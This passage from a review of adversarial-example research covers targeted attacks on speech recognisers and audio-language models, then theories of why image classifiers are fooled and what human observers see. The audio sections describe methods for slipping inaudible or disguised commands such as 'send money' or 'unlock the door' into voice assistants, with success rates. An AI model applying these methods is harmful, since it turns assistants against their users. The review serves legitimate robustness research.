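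An attacker can also do the opposite and hide speech from a recogniser by targeting an empty transcript. This was the easiest target, and a change below −45 dB was enough to silence any phrase. Carlini and Wagner used this result to explain why longer recordings are easier to attack. A long recording contains many sounds, so the attacker can silence the unwanted ones and keep those that fit the target. A short recording may lack some of the sounds required, in which case the attacker has to create them.

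### What listeners hear

Carlini and Wagner described the changes as nearly inaudible but did not test this on listeners. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) reports a listening test of the same method, applied to a newer recogniser called Lingvo. Listeners heard noise in 66% of the altered recordings and 19% of the originals. Noise alone does not make the attack fail, since people may still hear the original sentence, but it could make them suspicious.

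A loud sound can make quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, which a single loudness limit doesn't take into account. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) introduced attacks that exploit this effect, as MP3 compression does. Qin and colleagues calculated how loud the change could be at each frequency and moment before people would notice it, and penalised only the part above that threshold. Their attack reached the target on all 1,000 recordings, each with a different full sentence as its target. Listeners heard noise in 23% of a sample of these recordings, which was not significantly more than in the originals. When comparing the two versions directly, they picked the original as more natural 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

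### Playing the sound through the air

Carlini and Wagner's recordings stopped working when they played them through a loudspeaker and recorded them with a microphone. Even slight random noise spoiled the attack. The recordings could withstand such noise if they made the change to the audio about 10 dB louder, and MP3 compression if they made it about 15 dB louder. But a room also adds echoes, and loudspeakers and microphones cut off some frequencies.

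In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, Yakura and Sakuma (2018) overcame this for short phrases by averaging over simulated playback conditions, much as the turtle's designers averaged over views. They altered two four-second music clips so that DeepSpeech would transcribe them as "hello world", "open the door" or "ok google". All six pairings of clip and phrase worked in ten out of ten plays through a loudspeaker half a metre from the microphone, and in ten out of ten over FM radio. These rates are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers played 500 intermediate versions of each clip and reported the quietest one that never failed.

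The changes were much louder than the digital ones. Yakura and Sakuma measured them by signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the average power of the original sound with that of the change, so a higher ratio means a quieter change. The ratios ranged from 13.4 dB down to 0.2 dB, at which the change was almost as powerful as the music. Between 32% and 56% of listeners noticed something abnormal, but none heard the target phrase. Even when they could choose from eight phrases, at most two of the 25 listeners for each clip chose the right one.

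Full sentences were harder, and the earlier attacks never worked in simulated rooms, while Qin and colleagues' more robust version succeeded 63% to 65% of the time. Trying to hide the change from listeners reduced this to 50%, and 83% of listeners still heard noise. Qin and colleagues acknowledged that these recordings did not yet work in real rooms. *Imperio* (2019) reported success in real rooms against Kaldi, an older kind of recogniser that is only partly a neural network. The attack worked from metres away, even when the microphone picked up only reflected sound.

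### Current speech recognisers

Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, handles ordinary noise well because OpenAI trained it on a very large and varied collection of speech. *There is more than one kind of robustness* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) showed that this training did not protect it from changes computed by an attacker. Whisper produces its transcript one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. The attacker can therefore add up the losses for the target's tokens without considering alignments. The first token was especially hard to control, so Olivier and Raj gave its loss double weight.

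The target sentence was "OK Google, browse to evil.com". The attack produced this exact sentence for 53% to 100% of recordings, depending on the version of Whisper, with average signal-to-noise ratios of 27 to 41 dB. The test used only 17 recordings, so each one accounts for about 6 percentage points. Versions trained on many languages were generally harder to attack than English-only ones.

All these attacks need a new search for each recording, which is impractical if the attacker wants to interfere with live speech. Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026), in *GhostPrefix*, instead designed short sounds that work whatever the speaker says next. For a target t, they looked for the sound p that minimises

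the average of loss(p followed by x, t)

over many recordings x. The sound makes the recogniser write the target sentence and then the marker that ends a transcript. The recogniser stops there and never transcribes the speech that follows. In digital tests on eight versions of Whisper and Meta's Omnilingual ASR, sounds of about two to three seconds produced the exact target 84% to nearly 100% of the time.

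Liu and colleagues then made sounds that resembled a phone notification or a car horn and played them through a loudspeaker. The target sentences were "Disable the alarm", "You're fired" and "Make a purchase". A small version of Whisper transcribed the sounds as the target sentence 90% of the time in an office and 85% in a noisier flat. For a version of Omnilingual ASR, the rates were 97% in the office, 92% in the flat and 73% in a moving car. In the indoor tests the loudspeaker was only 10 cm from the victim's laptop, so the results don't show that the attack works across a room. Listeners rated the sounds 2.4 to 2.9 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.1 for real environmental sounds.

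Another version of the attack puts a chosen phrase at the start of the transcript and leaves the rest correct. In one demonstration, someone asked a voice assistant for the capital of the United States. The attack added "Give me a wrong answer" to the transcript, and the assistant replied that the capital was Albuquerque.

Audio-language models, which can answer spoken questions as well as transcribe speech, are vulnerable too. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) created noise that made Qwen2-Audio output commands such as "Hey Qwen, send money to X". The noise always worked when they fed it directly to the model. When they played it on a laptop and recorded it on a phone, it never worked if they had searched for it without simulating playback conditions, but it always worked if they had simulated enough of them.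 Each rate comes from only ten outputs. Changing the recording's sample rate by 20%, or compressing it with a neural network, reduced the success rate for "Hey Qwen" to zero, although an attacker who expected this might be able to adapt.

An attacker may not need access to the whole model. Qwen2-Audio turns sound into lists of numbers with Whisper's encoder, which anyone can download. In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) searched for a single change that, when added to almost any recording, would make the encoder's output resemble its output for a spoken command. They did this without using the derivatives of the language model that processes this output. For three target commands, including "Unlock the door", the model's transcript matched the command exactly in 73% to 93% of cases on average.

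This still requires the right encoder. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) took four attacks that researchers had designed on other recognisers and tested them on Whisper. None raised Whisper's word error rate, usually 4%, by more than about 1.5 percentage points. Attacks that cause so few errors of any kind are very unlikely to produce a chosen sentence. The other recognisers all used CTC, however, so attacks designed on a recogniser more like Whisper might work better.

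## A classifier trained only on targeted adversarial images

An attack that makes a network label a bird "cat" may exploit a quirk of that one network, or it may add something to the image that real photographs of cats also contain. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested which was true in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They gave every altered photograph its target label, so the labels looked wrong to people, and trained a new network only on these photographs. The new network classified ordinary photographs far better than chance.

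### The relabelling experiment

The experiment had four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on correctly labelled photographs.
2. For each training photograph x of class y, choose a target class t and use PGD to look for the x′ within the budget that has the lowest loss for t.
3. Label x′ as t and discard the original photograph.
4. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered photographs, then test it on unaltered ones with their correct labels.

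Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which groups 203 of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones, such as dogs, birds and insects. They limited the L2 size of each change to 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet. Under either limit, a change spread evenly over the image would be at most about two grey levels per value.

The experiment used two ways of choosing the target class t. In one version, t was random, with every class equally likely, so the original class gave no clue to the label. About a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images kept their correct label by chance. In the other version, t was always the next class in the list, so every altered bird was labelled "cat" and every altered deer "dog". The fixed version is the stricter test because the visible features of each class are always paired with the wrong label, so a network that learned to recognise birds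 by their beaks and wings would call them cats.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. On Restricted ImageNet, a model that always answered "dog" would score 58% if the test set has equally many images of each original class, because 118 of the 203 original classes are dogs. But the fixed-target training set gave dogs another label, so a network could hardly have learned to answer "dog" by default from it. The CIFAR-10 results also held up on a second test set that other researchers collected later, where accuracy was 55% for random targets and 44% for fixed ones.

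### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues explained the result by dividing the patterns in images into two kinds. Their definitions are for two classes, with labels y = 1 and y = −1. A feature f is any function that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its average square is 1. It is useful if, for some ρ > 0,

average of [y × f(x)] ≥ ρ,

which means that it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if, for some γ > 0,

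average of [the smallest y × f(x + δ) for any δ within the budget] ≥ γ,

so that it still tends to agree with the label after the worst change an attacker can make. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second, even with γ = 0.

Suppose an image consists of two numbers. The first, x₁, is 1 or −1 and matches the label y in 80% of images. The second, x₂, is faint but always equals 0.01 × y. Let the features be f₁ = x₁ and f₂ = 100 × x₂, and suppose the attacker can change x₁ and x₂ by up to 0.05 each.

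| Feature | Average of y × f | Average after the worst change |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0.6 | 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55 |
| f₂ | 1 | 1 − 5 = −4 |

The faint feature, f₂, is the better predictor of labels on ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse it completely. Ordinary training rewards a classifier only for using features that agree with the labels, so it does not discourage the use of f₂.

The new training set labels each attacked image with the attacker's target class. For example, the attack turns a typical image with y = 1 from (1, 0.01) into (0.95, −0.04), and its new label is −1. The sign of f₂ matches the new label in every image, while the sign of f₁ matches it in only 20%. A new classifier that relies on f₂ will therefore be right about every ordinary image, but one that relies on f₁ will learn the reverse of the correct rule and be right about only 20% of them.

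The same reasoning applies to the fixed-target photographs. Their visible content pointed to the wrong classes, so the new network must have learned from the small changes. Those changes could help it with unaltered photographs only if photographs of the target class naturally contain similar patterns. Labeling an altered bird "cat" is still an error by the definition used here, but the classifier may be responding to a real pattern in photographs of cats that people ignore. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical analysis, suggests that people may miss such patterns because their eyesight is not sharp enough or they cannot take in fine detail spread over a whole image.

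Two further tests support this. In the first, Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network instead of an ordinary one to compute the changes to the photographs. Such a network should make little use of non-robust features, and the small changes seldom altered its answer. The table shows how often the new CIFAR-10 network gave the correct label, and how often it gave the next label in the list, as it would if it had learned from the visible content of its training images.

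| Network used to alter the photographs | Correct label | Next label in the list |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 5.8% | 65.5% |

When the changes to the images contained little evidence for the target class, the new network learned to label birds as cats. Training on mislabelled photographs therefore does not by itself produce correct answers.

The second test removed non-robust features from the training data. For each photograph, the researchers altered a second, randomly chosen photograph until an adversarially trained network represented the two in nearly the same way. The altered image should keep the features that this network uses and scramble the rest. A network trained normally on these images classified 85.4% of unaltered test photographs correctly, and about 48% under attack with an L2 budget of 0.25. A network trained normally on the original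 photographs got only 4.5% right under the same attack. The training data therefore contribute substantially to the vulnerability, although adversarial training did much better under this attack, at 82.5%.

### Can something else explain the result?

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), one of several replies to the paper in the online journal *Distill*, examined whether the attack had added faint traces of robust features to the images. In the two-number example with random targets, f₁ starts out unrelated to the new label, but the attack shifts it by 0.05 towards that label, and a new classifier could learn from that shift. Goh trained a linear classifier on ten features that provably withstand small changes. It reached 23.5% on CIFAR-10 after training on the random-target images, so some of the success with those images came from robust features. After training on the fixed-target images,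 it reached only 6.8%, which is below chance. The fixed-target result is therefore better evidence for the paper's claim, even though its accuracy is lower.

Another explanation is that the new network imitates the old one. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, briefly trained a network on CIFAR-10, kept only the 18,768 training photographs that it misclassified, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained on these unaltered, mislabelled photographs scored 49.7% on the ordinary test. Wallace also had a digit classifier label pictures of clothing and trained a new network on the results. This network classified 91% of real digits correctly, although it had seen none in training. Wallace concluded that the wrong labels leak information about the network that produced them, even when the images are unaltered.

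Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that this restates their own hypothesis. Their experiment worked when the new network had a different architecture, so the new network cannot have copied the old one's weights. It could only have learned the same features, and these would not help with new photographs unless they were good features. For example, a network that takes green backgrounds as a sign of frogs will mislabel a horse on grass as a frog, and a second network can learn from that error to associate green with frogs.

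This answer convincingly explains why the new network generalises, but it also weakens the reading that learning from errors is peculiar to adversarial images, because Wallace's photographs contained their misleading patterns from the start. The relabelling experiment also shows that a tiny, deliberate change can supply such a pattern.

### Targeted images that do not teach the target class

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, set out to make targeted images that fool one network without containing any useful evidence for the target. To attack a network f, Nakkiran trained ten more networks of the same design and searched for the x′ that minimises

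loss of f(x′, t) + average loss of the ten other networks(x′, y).

The first term pushes f towards the target label. The second term rewards changes that leave the other networks confident in the correct label, which should rule out any pattern that networks generally associate with t. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets. The table's second and third columns show how often the altered images received the target label, and the last two show how a network trained on those images classified ordinary test photographs.

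| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Target label from f | Target label from a fresh network | Correct label after relabelled training | Next label after relabelled training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's images fooled the classifier f almost every time but hardly ever fooled a separately trained network. A new network trained on the images learned nothing useful about the target classes. From birds labeled as cats, it learned to call birds cats, as a person would have. So an attacker can make a classifier assign a chosen label to an image without adding any pattern that real members of the target class share.

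The attack may also have strengthened the evidence for the correct class, because the second term of the loss rewards any change that raises the ten networks' confidence in that class. An image that f classified as "cat" may therefore have contained more evidence for "bird" than the original did. That would make f's error more striking, but it would also make the visible class easier for the new network to learn. The new network's failure to learn the target class may therefore come from a less neutral test than it seems.

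Engstrom and colleagues accepted the result. They said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that eliminating the examples that don't will not be enough to make a classifier robust. They also saw the result as support for their view of transfer between models, because the images that did not transfer were also the ones that failed to produce a classifier that worked on ordinary images.

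The rows for PGD qualify one of their claims. They had argued that the new network relied more on the faint patterns than on the visible ones, because it gave the correct label far more often than the next one. When Nakkiran altered the images with ordinary PGD and an L-infinity budget of 8/255, a network trained on them gave the correct label 23.7% of the time and the next one 40.4%, although that budget allowed larger changes overall than theirs. How much a network learns from the changes evidently depends on how the attacker makes them.

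The definition of a feature has problems too. Nakkiran called it vacuous, because for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all natural data. Goh's second reply, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), argued that a robust, useful feature combined with a fragile, useless one can count as a single useful, non-robust feature. Engstrom and colleagues conceded that their definition allows such mixtures, but pointed out that mixtures can't explain the experiment's result. An attack on a mixture would reverse only the useless part, and the new network would then fail the ordinary test, so the experiment is still evidence for useful, fragile patterns despite the problems with the definition.

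### A tilted boundary

The relabelling experiment concerns what the learned boundary responds to rather than its shape. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) had earlier proposed a shape for the boundary. Natural images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A boundary can tilt far in a direction of little variation and still separate the classes almost as well, but it passes very close to the images.

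In one example, the data are normally distributed, with a variance of 1 in one direction and a millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the label of only 0.2% of the data. But the distance from a typical point to the boundary is proportional to the cosine of the angle, so the tilt reduces that distance to about a sixth of what it was.

Tanay and Griffin suspected that the decision boundaries of deep networks tilt because the networks overfit, meaning that they fit chance patterns in the training set. Their account differs from others in implying that the changes an attacker finds should be useless for recognising new images, and that regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting such patterns, should remove the vulnerability.

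They tested this on 3s and 7s from MNIST, using linear SVMs at seven strengths of regularisation. With the strongest, the angle between the classifier's weight vector and the difference between the average 3 and the average 7 was only 4°. With the weakest, the angle was 83°, and a faint, noise-like change could switch the label. Test errors were lowest at a medium strength and rose again as weaker regularisation let the classifier overfit.

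Nakkiran's reply gives a second example, in which the task was to separate black squares from white ones. The pixels were slightly noisy, and 10% of the labels were wrong. On a scale from −1 to 1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when Nakkiran trained a deep network until it fitted 99.9% of its 10,000 training images, including those with wrong labels, a change of 0.01 could change its answer on almost every test image. The network had been robust after its first pass through the data. The squares contain no faint pattern that predicts their colour, so overfitting alone caused the weakness.

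For photographs, the relabelling experiment contradicts the overfitting hypothesis, at least as a full explanation, because the changes helped a new network classify new images. The tilt could still be real. In the two-number example, x₂ varies a hundred times less than x₁, but leaning towards x₂ raises a classifier's accuracy from 80% to 100%. Tanay and Griffin allowed for useful tilts like this but did not expect them to cause the errors of deep networks.

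*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the decision boundary's tilt. This would explain its finding that adversarial images stay closer to natural images when the network they target was trained against stronger attacks.

### A boundary that clings to the images

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, proposed that the boundary runs almost alongside the natural images instead of cutting between them. They treat natural images as points on a thin sheet in a much larger space. In their account, training first quickly pulls the boundary close to the whole sheet, then slowly presses shallow dimples into the boundary so that each image ends up on the correct side. Cats might lie just above the boundary and bowls of guacamole just below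 it. An attacker who wants a cat labelled "guacamole" moves the image a tiny distance straight down, off the sheet, rather than along the sheet towards real guacamole.

This picture gives a different explanation of the relabelling experiment. Suppose the sheet is at height 0 and the first network's boundary passes under the cats at −ε and over the guacamole at ε. The attack moves the cats down to −2ε and labels them "guacamole", and moves the guacamole up to 2ε and labels it "cat". Training a second network on these images bends its boundary to pass ε above the lowered cats, at −ε, and ε below the raised guacamole, at ε. This is the same boundary as before, so the second network labels the original cats correctly. The explanation does not require natural pictures of guacamole to contain a faint pattern of their own, although Shamir and colleagues regard it as compatible with the account that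 does.

Under this account, an attack confined to the sheet should need a much larger change, and that change should look like the target class. Shamir and colleagues approximated the sheet with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, and compared attacks along the sheet with attacks away from it.

| Images | Dimensions of the sheet / of the images | Distance needed along the sheet | Distance needed off the sheet |
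|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 / 784 | 3.6 times | 1.03 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 / 3,072 | 6.2 times | 1.01 times |
| ImageNet | 3,584 / 150,528 | 5.7 times | 1.02 times |

The distances are relative to an unrestricted attack. On CIFAR-10, changes along the sheet were also meaningful to people. For instance, the attack coloured an aeroplane and shortened its wings to turn it into a bird.

This fits the prediction, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the sheet has so few dimensions that almost any direction leads off it. On MNIST and ImageNet, a larger part of the attacks' changes lay along the sheet than Shamir and colleagues calculated for a random change. Their approximation of the sheet is also rough. The reconstruction error they report for CIFAR-10 implies that the approximate sheet was about 0.55 away from a typical photograph, while an attack needed to move the photograph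 only 0.30. Some of what they counted as "off the sheet" could therefore be natural variation that the autoencoder missed, including faint patterns of the kind Ilyas and colleagues had in mind.

The two accounts also differ on adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues expect it to make a network use different features, whereas Shamir and colleagues expect nearly the same boundary with deeper dimples. The filtered training images support the first view, because ordinary training on them, without attacks, produced a fairly robust network. Nakkiran's images are also hard to explain with dimples. They too crossed the boundary of f, so under the simple version of the dimple account a new network should have learned from them, but it did not. The account may still be able to explain this, because thousands of directions lead off the sheet, but Shamir and colleagues name transfer between different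 networks as the main problem they have not solved.

*Persistent Classification* (Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues, 2024) reports evidence on whether the boundary is flat or curved. The researchers measured how much random noise they could add to an image before a network stopped giving it the same label at least 70% of the time. For VGG16 and photographs of goldfinches, the average tolerance was noise with a standard deviation of 0.0146, but only 0.0011 after targeted attacks. Along a straight path from one goldfinch to its altered version, the tolerance fell abruptly at the boundary. A flat boundary would give similar tolerance at equal distances on either side, so this one probably curves in a way that leaves more of the surrounding space to the source class. This is evidence against a flat, tilted boundary and is compatible with dimples. But the paper also found that straight lines between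 ordinary test images tended to cross the boundary at a slant, as they would if it were tilted.

### Features that share directions

A more recent account is based on superposition, the idea that networks may represent more features than they have dimensions, which is possible only if the features' directions overlap. Suppose a network stores three features, A, B and C, as arrows 120° apart on a plane, and reads each one by taking the dot product with its arrow. The cosine of 120° is −0.5, so raising B by ε lowers the reading for A by 0.5ε. If an attacker can change each feature by ε, lowering A and raising B and C reduces the reading for A by 2ε. If the three arrows were at right angles, it would fall by only ε. With 100 other features that each overlap with A by 0.1, it would fall by 11ε.

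The boundary for A therefore tilts towards the directions of unrelated features. Unlike other explanations, this one predicts that a network becomes easier to attack as it represents more features per dimension, even if each feature is robust by itself and the network has not overfitted.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports this pattern in small artificial networks. Their vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. The paper draws only tentative conclusions about how far this explains adversarial examples in practice. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) confirms in artificial settings that superposition is enough to cause this vulnerability. It also reports that networks trained on similar data develop similar overlaps between features, which could explain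 why attacks transfer from one network to another.

Gorton and Lewis (2025) went further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggesting that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In toy models, they found that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and that adversarial training changed the amount of superposition. In ResNet18, a network for real images, they showed only that adversarial training changed superposition. This leaves open whether superposition makes such networks vulnerable or adversarial training affects superposition and vulnerability separately.

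The relabelling experiment is harder to explain on this account. Shared overlaps could explain why several networks classify an altered bird as a cat. But if the alteration consists mostly of features that have little to do with cats, it is unclear why training on the altered images should help a new network recognise real cats. Nakkiran's images are easier to explain, since they may exploit overlaps that only one network has.

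## Human observers as the measure of the true boundary

Human judgment determines whether an altered photograph still belongs to its source class, but few attack studies include human observers. The 2015 study of handwritten digits did, while most later work has assumed that keeping the alteration small preserves the true class. Experiments on human vision have since tested that assumption by showing people images computed to fool networks.

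### Brief glimpses

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed altered photographs to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds. Ten flashes of high-contrast noise followed each one to limit how long the brain could keep processing it. The viewers then chose between two classes: cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage.

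Nobody can compute derivatives for a person, so the researchers attacked ten ImageNet networks at once, hoping a change that fooled all of them would also fool people. To each network they added a layer that blurred the image towards its edges, as the human eye does. The L-infinity limit let them change each pixel value by up to 32 of 255 grey levels, which is large enough to notice.

Any change this large might make people less accurate simply by degrading the image, so as a control the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. The flipped versions contained just as much distortion but had almost no effect on two test networks. People made more mistakes with the upright versions: 22 of 35 did worse with them when sorting cats from dogs, as did 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes and 23 of 32 for the vegetables. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations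 influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports what appears to be the same experiment, and estimates the increase in errors over the flipped control at 4 to 9 percentage points.

In a second test, neither of the answers viewers could choose was correct. For example, they might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog", with a budget of 40, and have to call it a cat or a dog. In all three groups they chose the target more than half the time, and the bias was clearest when they answered quickly. This is better evidence of a targeted effect, because damage to the picture alone wouldn't favour one wrong answer over the other.

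The experiment also raises a problem of definition, because if the true class is whatever a person sees, no image can fool a person. Elsayed and colleagues therefore used unhurried people as the standard for hurried ones. They took the label of the original photograph as correct and judged that the changes were too small to change the label that someone with unlimited time would give. Their evidence was thin, mainly the published examples and an email survey of 13 people. Veerabadran and colleagues later gave people unlimited time to tell the altered cats from the altered dogs. The error rate was 13.5% with the upright perturbations and 8.9% with the flipped ones, so people usually still saw the original animal. The researchers suspected that the upright changes sometimes hid parts of the picture that viewers needed.

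### Comparisons without a time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues then ran three experiments with smaller perturbation budgets, from 2 to 16 grey levels, and nearly 400 people in each. In every trial, participants viewed two altered versions of the same photograph side by side for as long as they liked and chose which looked more like a member of some class.

In the most informative of these experiments, the photograph belonged to neither of the classes in question. For example, one version of an omelette photograph might be altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants judged which version looked more like a cat in some blocks of trials, and which looked more like a truck in others. Their answers depended on the question, so they can't have been simply picking the more distorted image.

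With a budget of 2, people chose the version the attack favoured on 52% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A network not used to make the images did so on 85.3% of trials. Across all four budgets, the average human bias in this experiment was 5 to 7 percentage points.

An effect this small doesn't invalidate the definition. When asked directly what a single altered image showed, people made relatively few errors, even at a budget of 16. The comparison reveals the bias only because the original class is not among the answers. An omelette that looks very slightly more like a cat than another omelette does is still an omelette, so a network that labels it "cat" is wrong.

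The choice of answers offered to participants can also make people seem to agree with networks more than they do. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people could anticipate the labels networks gave to many kinds of adversarial image, including television static and 3D objects. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* argues instead that the participants were making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. With different images and more carefully chosen answers, agreement between people and networks fell to near chance.

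### Changes that move people into a chosen category

Most of the networks in these experiments were trained in the ordinary way. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used adversarially trained networks in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* and found much larger effects. They showed each image for 200 milliseconds, with no noise afterwards, and asked 119 people to choose among nine kinds of animal, such as dog, bird, crab and insect.

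They made the changes with targeted PGD and limited their L2 size to 30 on images of 224 by 224 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1. A change of 30 spread evenly over an image shifts each colour value by about 20 grey levels. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and random noise of size 30 doesn't stop people from recognising an object.

When the guiding network had been trained against attacks of L2 size 3 or 10, people chose the target category about 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. Changes computed on an ordinary network had no targeted effect, and neither did blending the photograph with a picture of the target animal within the same size limit. In a separate untargeted test with the network trained at size 3, about 90% of people's answers differed from the original category.

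The direction of the change mattered more than its size, which can't explain the difference from the earlier experiments. A budget of 32 grey levels per value allows an L2 size of up to 49 at this resolution, more than Gaziv and colleagues used. As the relabelling experiment suggested, an attack on an ordinary network can succeed by adding faint patterns that people overlook. Many of these patterns have little effect on an adversarially trained network, so the attack has to add something that people can see too, such as a beak or a shell.

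The effect didn't depend on carefully chosen photographs. When the researchers started from pictures collected from the internet and social media, people still chose the target 55% of the time. In the untargeted test, varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, so haste is probably not the main cause.

People still needed a change about twice as large to abandon the original category as often as a second network with the same adversarial training did. Changes within a certain range of sizes therefore often fool the network but not people, and above that range both tend to switch categories.

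### When people follow the change

In that upper range, a targeted attack can fail because it changes the input's true class. If an attacker alters a photograph of a dog until the network labels it "bird" and people also see a bird, the input has crossed the true boundary as well as the learned one. The network's label is then correct, so the image is not adversarial.

The 60% figure alone doesn't show how often this happened, because it combines many images and many people. For every image, 60% of viewers might have chosen the new class, or all viewers might have chosen it for 60% of the images and none for the rest. For digits, Tramèr and colleagues required 70% of viewers to agree on a new class. By that rule, no image changed class in the first case and 60% did in the second. Viewers also had to choose from nine fixed answers, so they couldn't report a dog with feathers.

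An L-infinity budget of 8/255, the standard for small photographs, can sometimes be enough to change what people see. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks with this budget on a classifier for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Observers overwhelmingly saw one altered house as a road, which was also the model's label, and consistently saw an altered sea as a mountain. Both would count as successful attacks in a standard test, but two examples don't show how common such cases are.

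One could avoid the problem by defining the true class as whatever stood in front of the camera, so that a dog would remain a dog however the picture looked. This works for the spectacle frames, but less well for a digitally altered picture, which Elsayed and colleagues point out is probably no longer a photograph of any real scene.

### The opposite error

A model can also be wrong because its label stays the same when the true class changes. Tramèr and colleagues call such an input an invariance adversarial example. It differs from a correctly classified original by no more than the perturbation budget, and the model gives it the original's label, but people see a different class.

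One budget can contain both errors. Suppose an image of a 3 lies at the centre of a sheet of paper. The true boundary is a vertical line 2 cm to the right of the centre, and people see a 5 in everything beyond it. The learned boundary is a horizontal line 1 cm above the centre, and the model labels everything above it "5". The budget is a circle of radius 3 cm around the centre.

A point 2 cm straight up is inside the circle. People still see a 3 there, but the model labels it "5", so this is an ordinary evasion attack. A point 2.5 cm to the right is also inside the circle, but people see a 5 there and the model still labels it "3". Both points lie in the region of disagreement. An attacker who wanted a 5 labelled "3" would be looking for a point like the second, although this search started from a 3.

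Suppose a defender trains the model to answer "3" throughout the circle. This corrects the first point, but the model is now wrong about every point in the circle that lies beyond the vertical line. If the defender shrinks the circle to less than 2 cm, training no longer teaches the model wrong answers, but it doesn't protect the model further up the page, where people still see a 3. No circle can match the true boundary, because the boundary is close in one direction and far away in another. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing a distance measure that always matches the true classes is as hard as solving the classification problem.

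In their digit study, Tramèr and colleagues also tested L-infinity budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. An algorithm made some of the images, and one of the researchers made the others in an image editor. The table shows how often at least 70% of the people who judged an image agreed on a new digit.

| L-infinity budget | Made by algorithm | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
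| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

One defended network came with a mathematical proof that it would keep the correct label on at least 87% of test digits, whatever an attacker did within a budget of 0.4. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the label won't change, even if the attacker's changes make people see a different digit. On the 100 images that the algorithm made with this budget, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched what people now saw only 63% of the time. On the 50 handmade images, its label matched what people saw 12% of the time.

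Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks against increasingly large attacks. Those trained against larger attacks matched people's labels less often on digits whose class had changed. Such networks can still do well on ordinary tests because the test digits are so uniform. In MNIST, for instance, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, and small changes in brightness barely affect that number, but the clue can miss an 8 drawn with thin strokes. Adding shifted and rotated digits to the training data reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

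The same problem arises in photographs with small objects. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change of L2 size 19. Random noise of that size was imperceptible, but a classifier that ignored every change of that size would have to label the pineapple a goldfinch.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) studied a related failure in which the object disappears and nothing replaces it. The attack changes an image visibly and by a large amount while keeping the network's original label. With changes of L2 size 16 to CIFAR-10 photographs, the attacked network still gave every image its original label with nearly full confidence, but a second network recognised only 48.5% of them. The second network stood in for human viewers, and the only direct human evidence was a pilot with five people. If people can't tell what an image shows,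 it has no true class, so it resembles the fooling images more than it resembles a 3 that has become a 5.

### How high a robustness score can go

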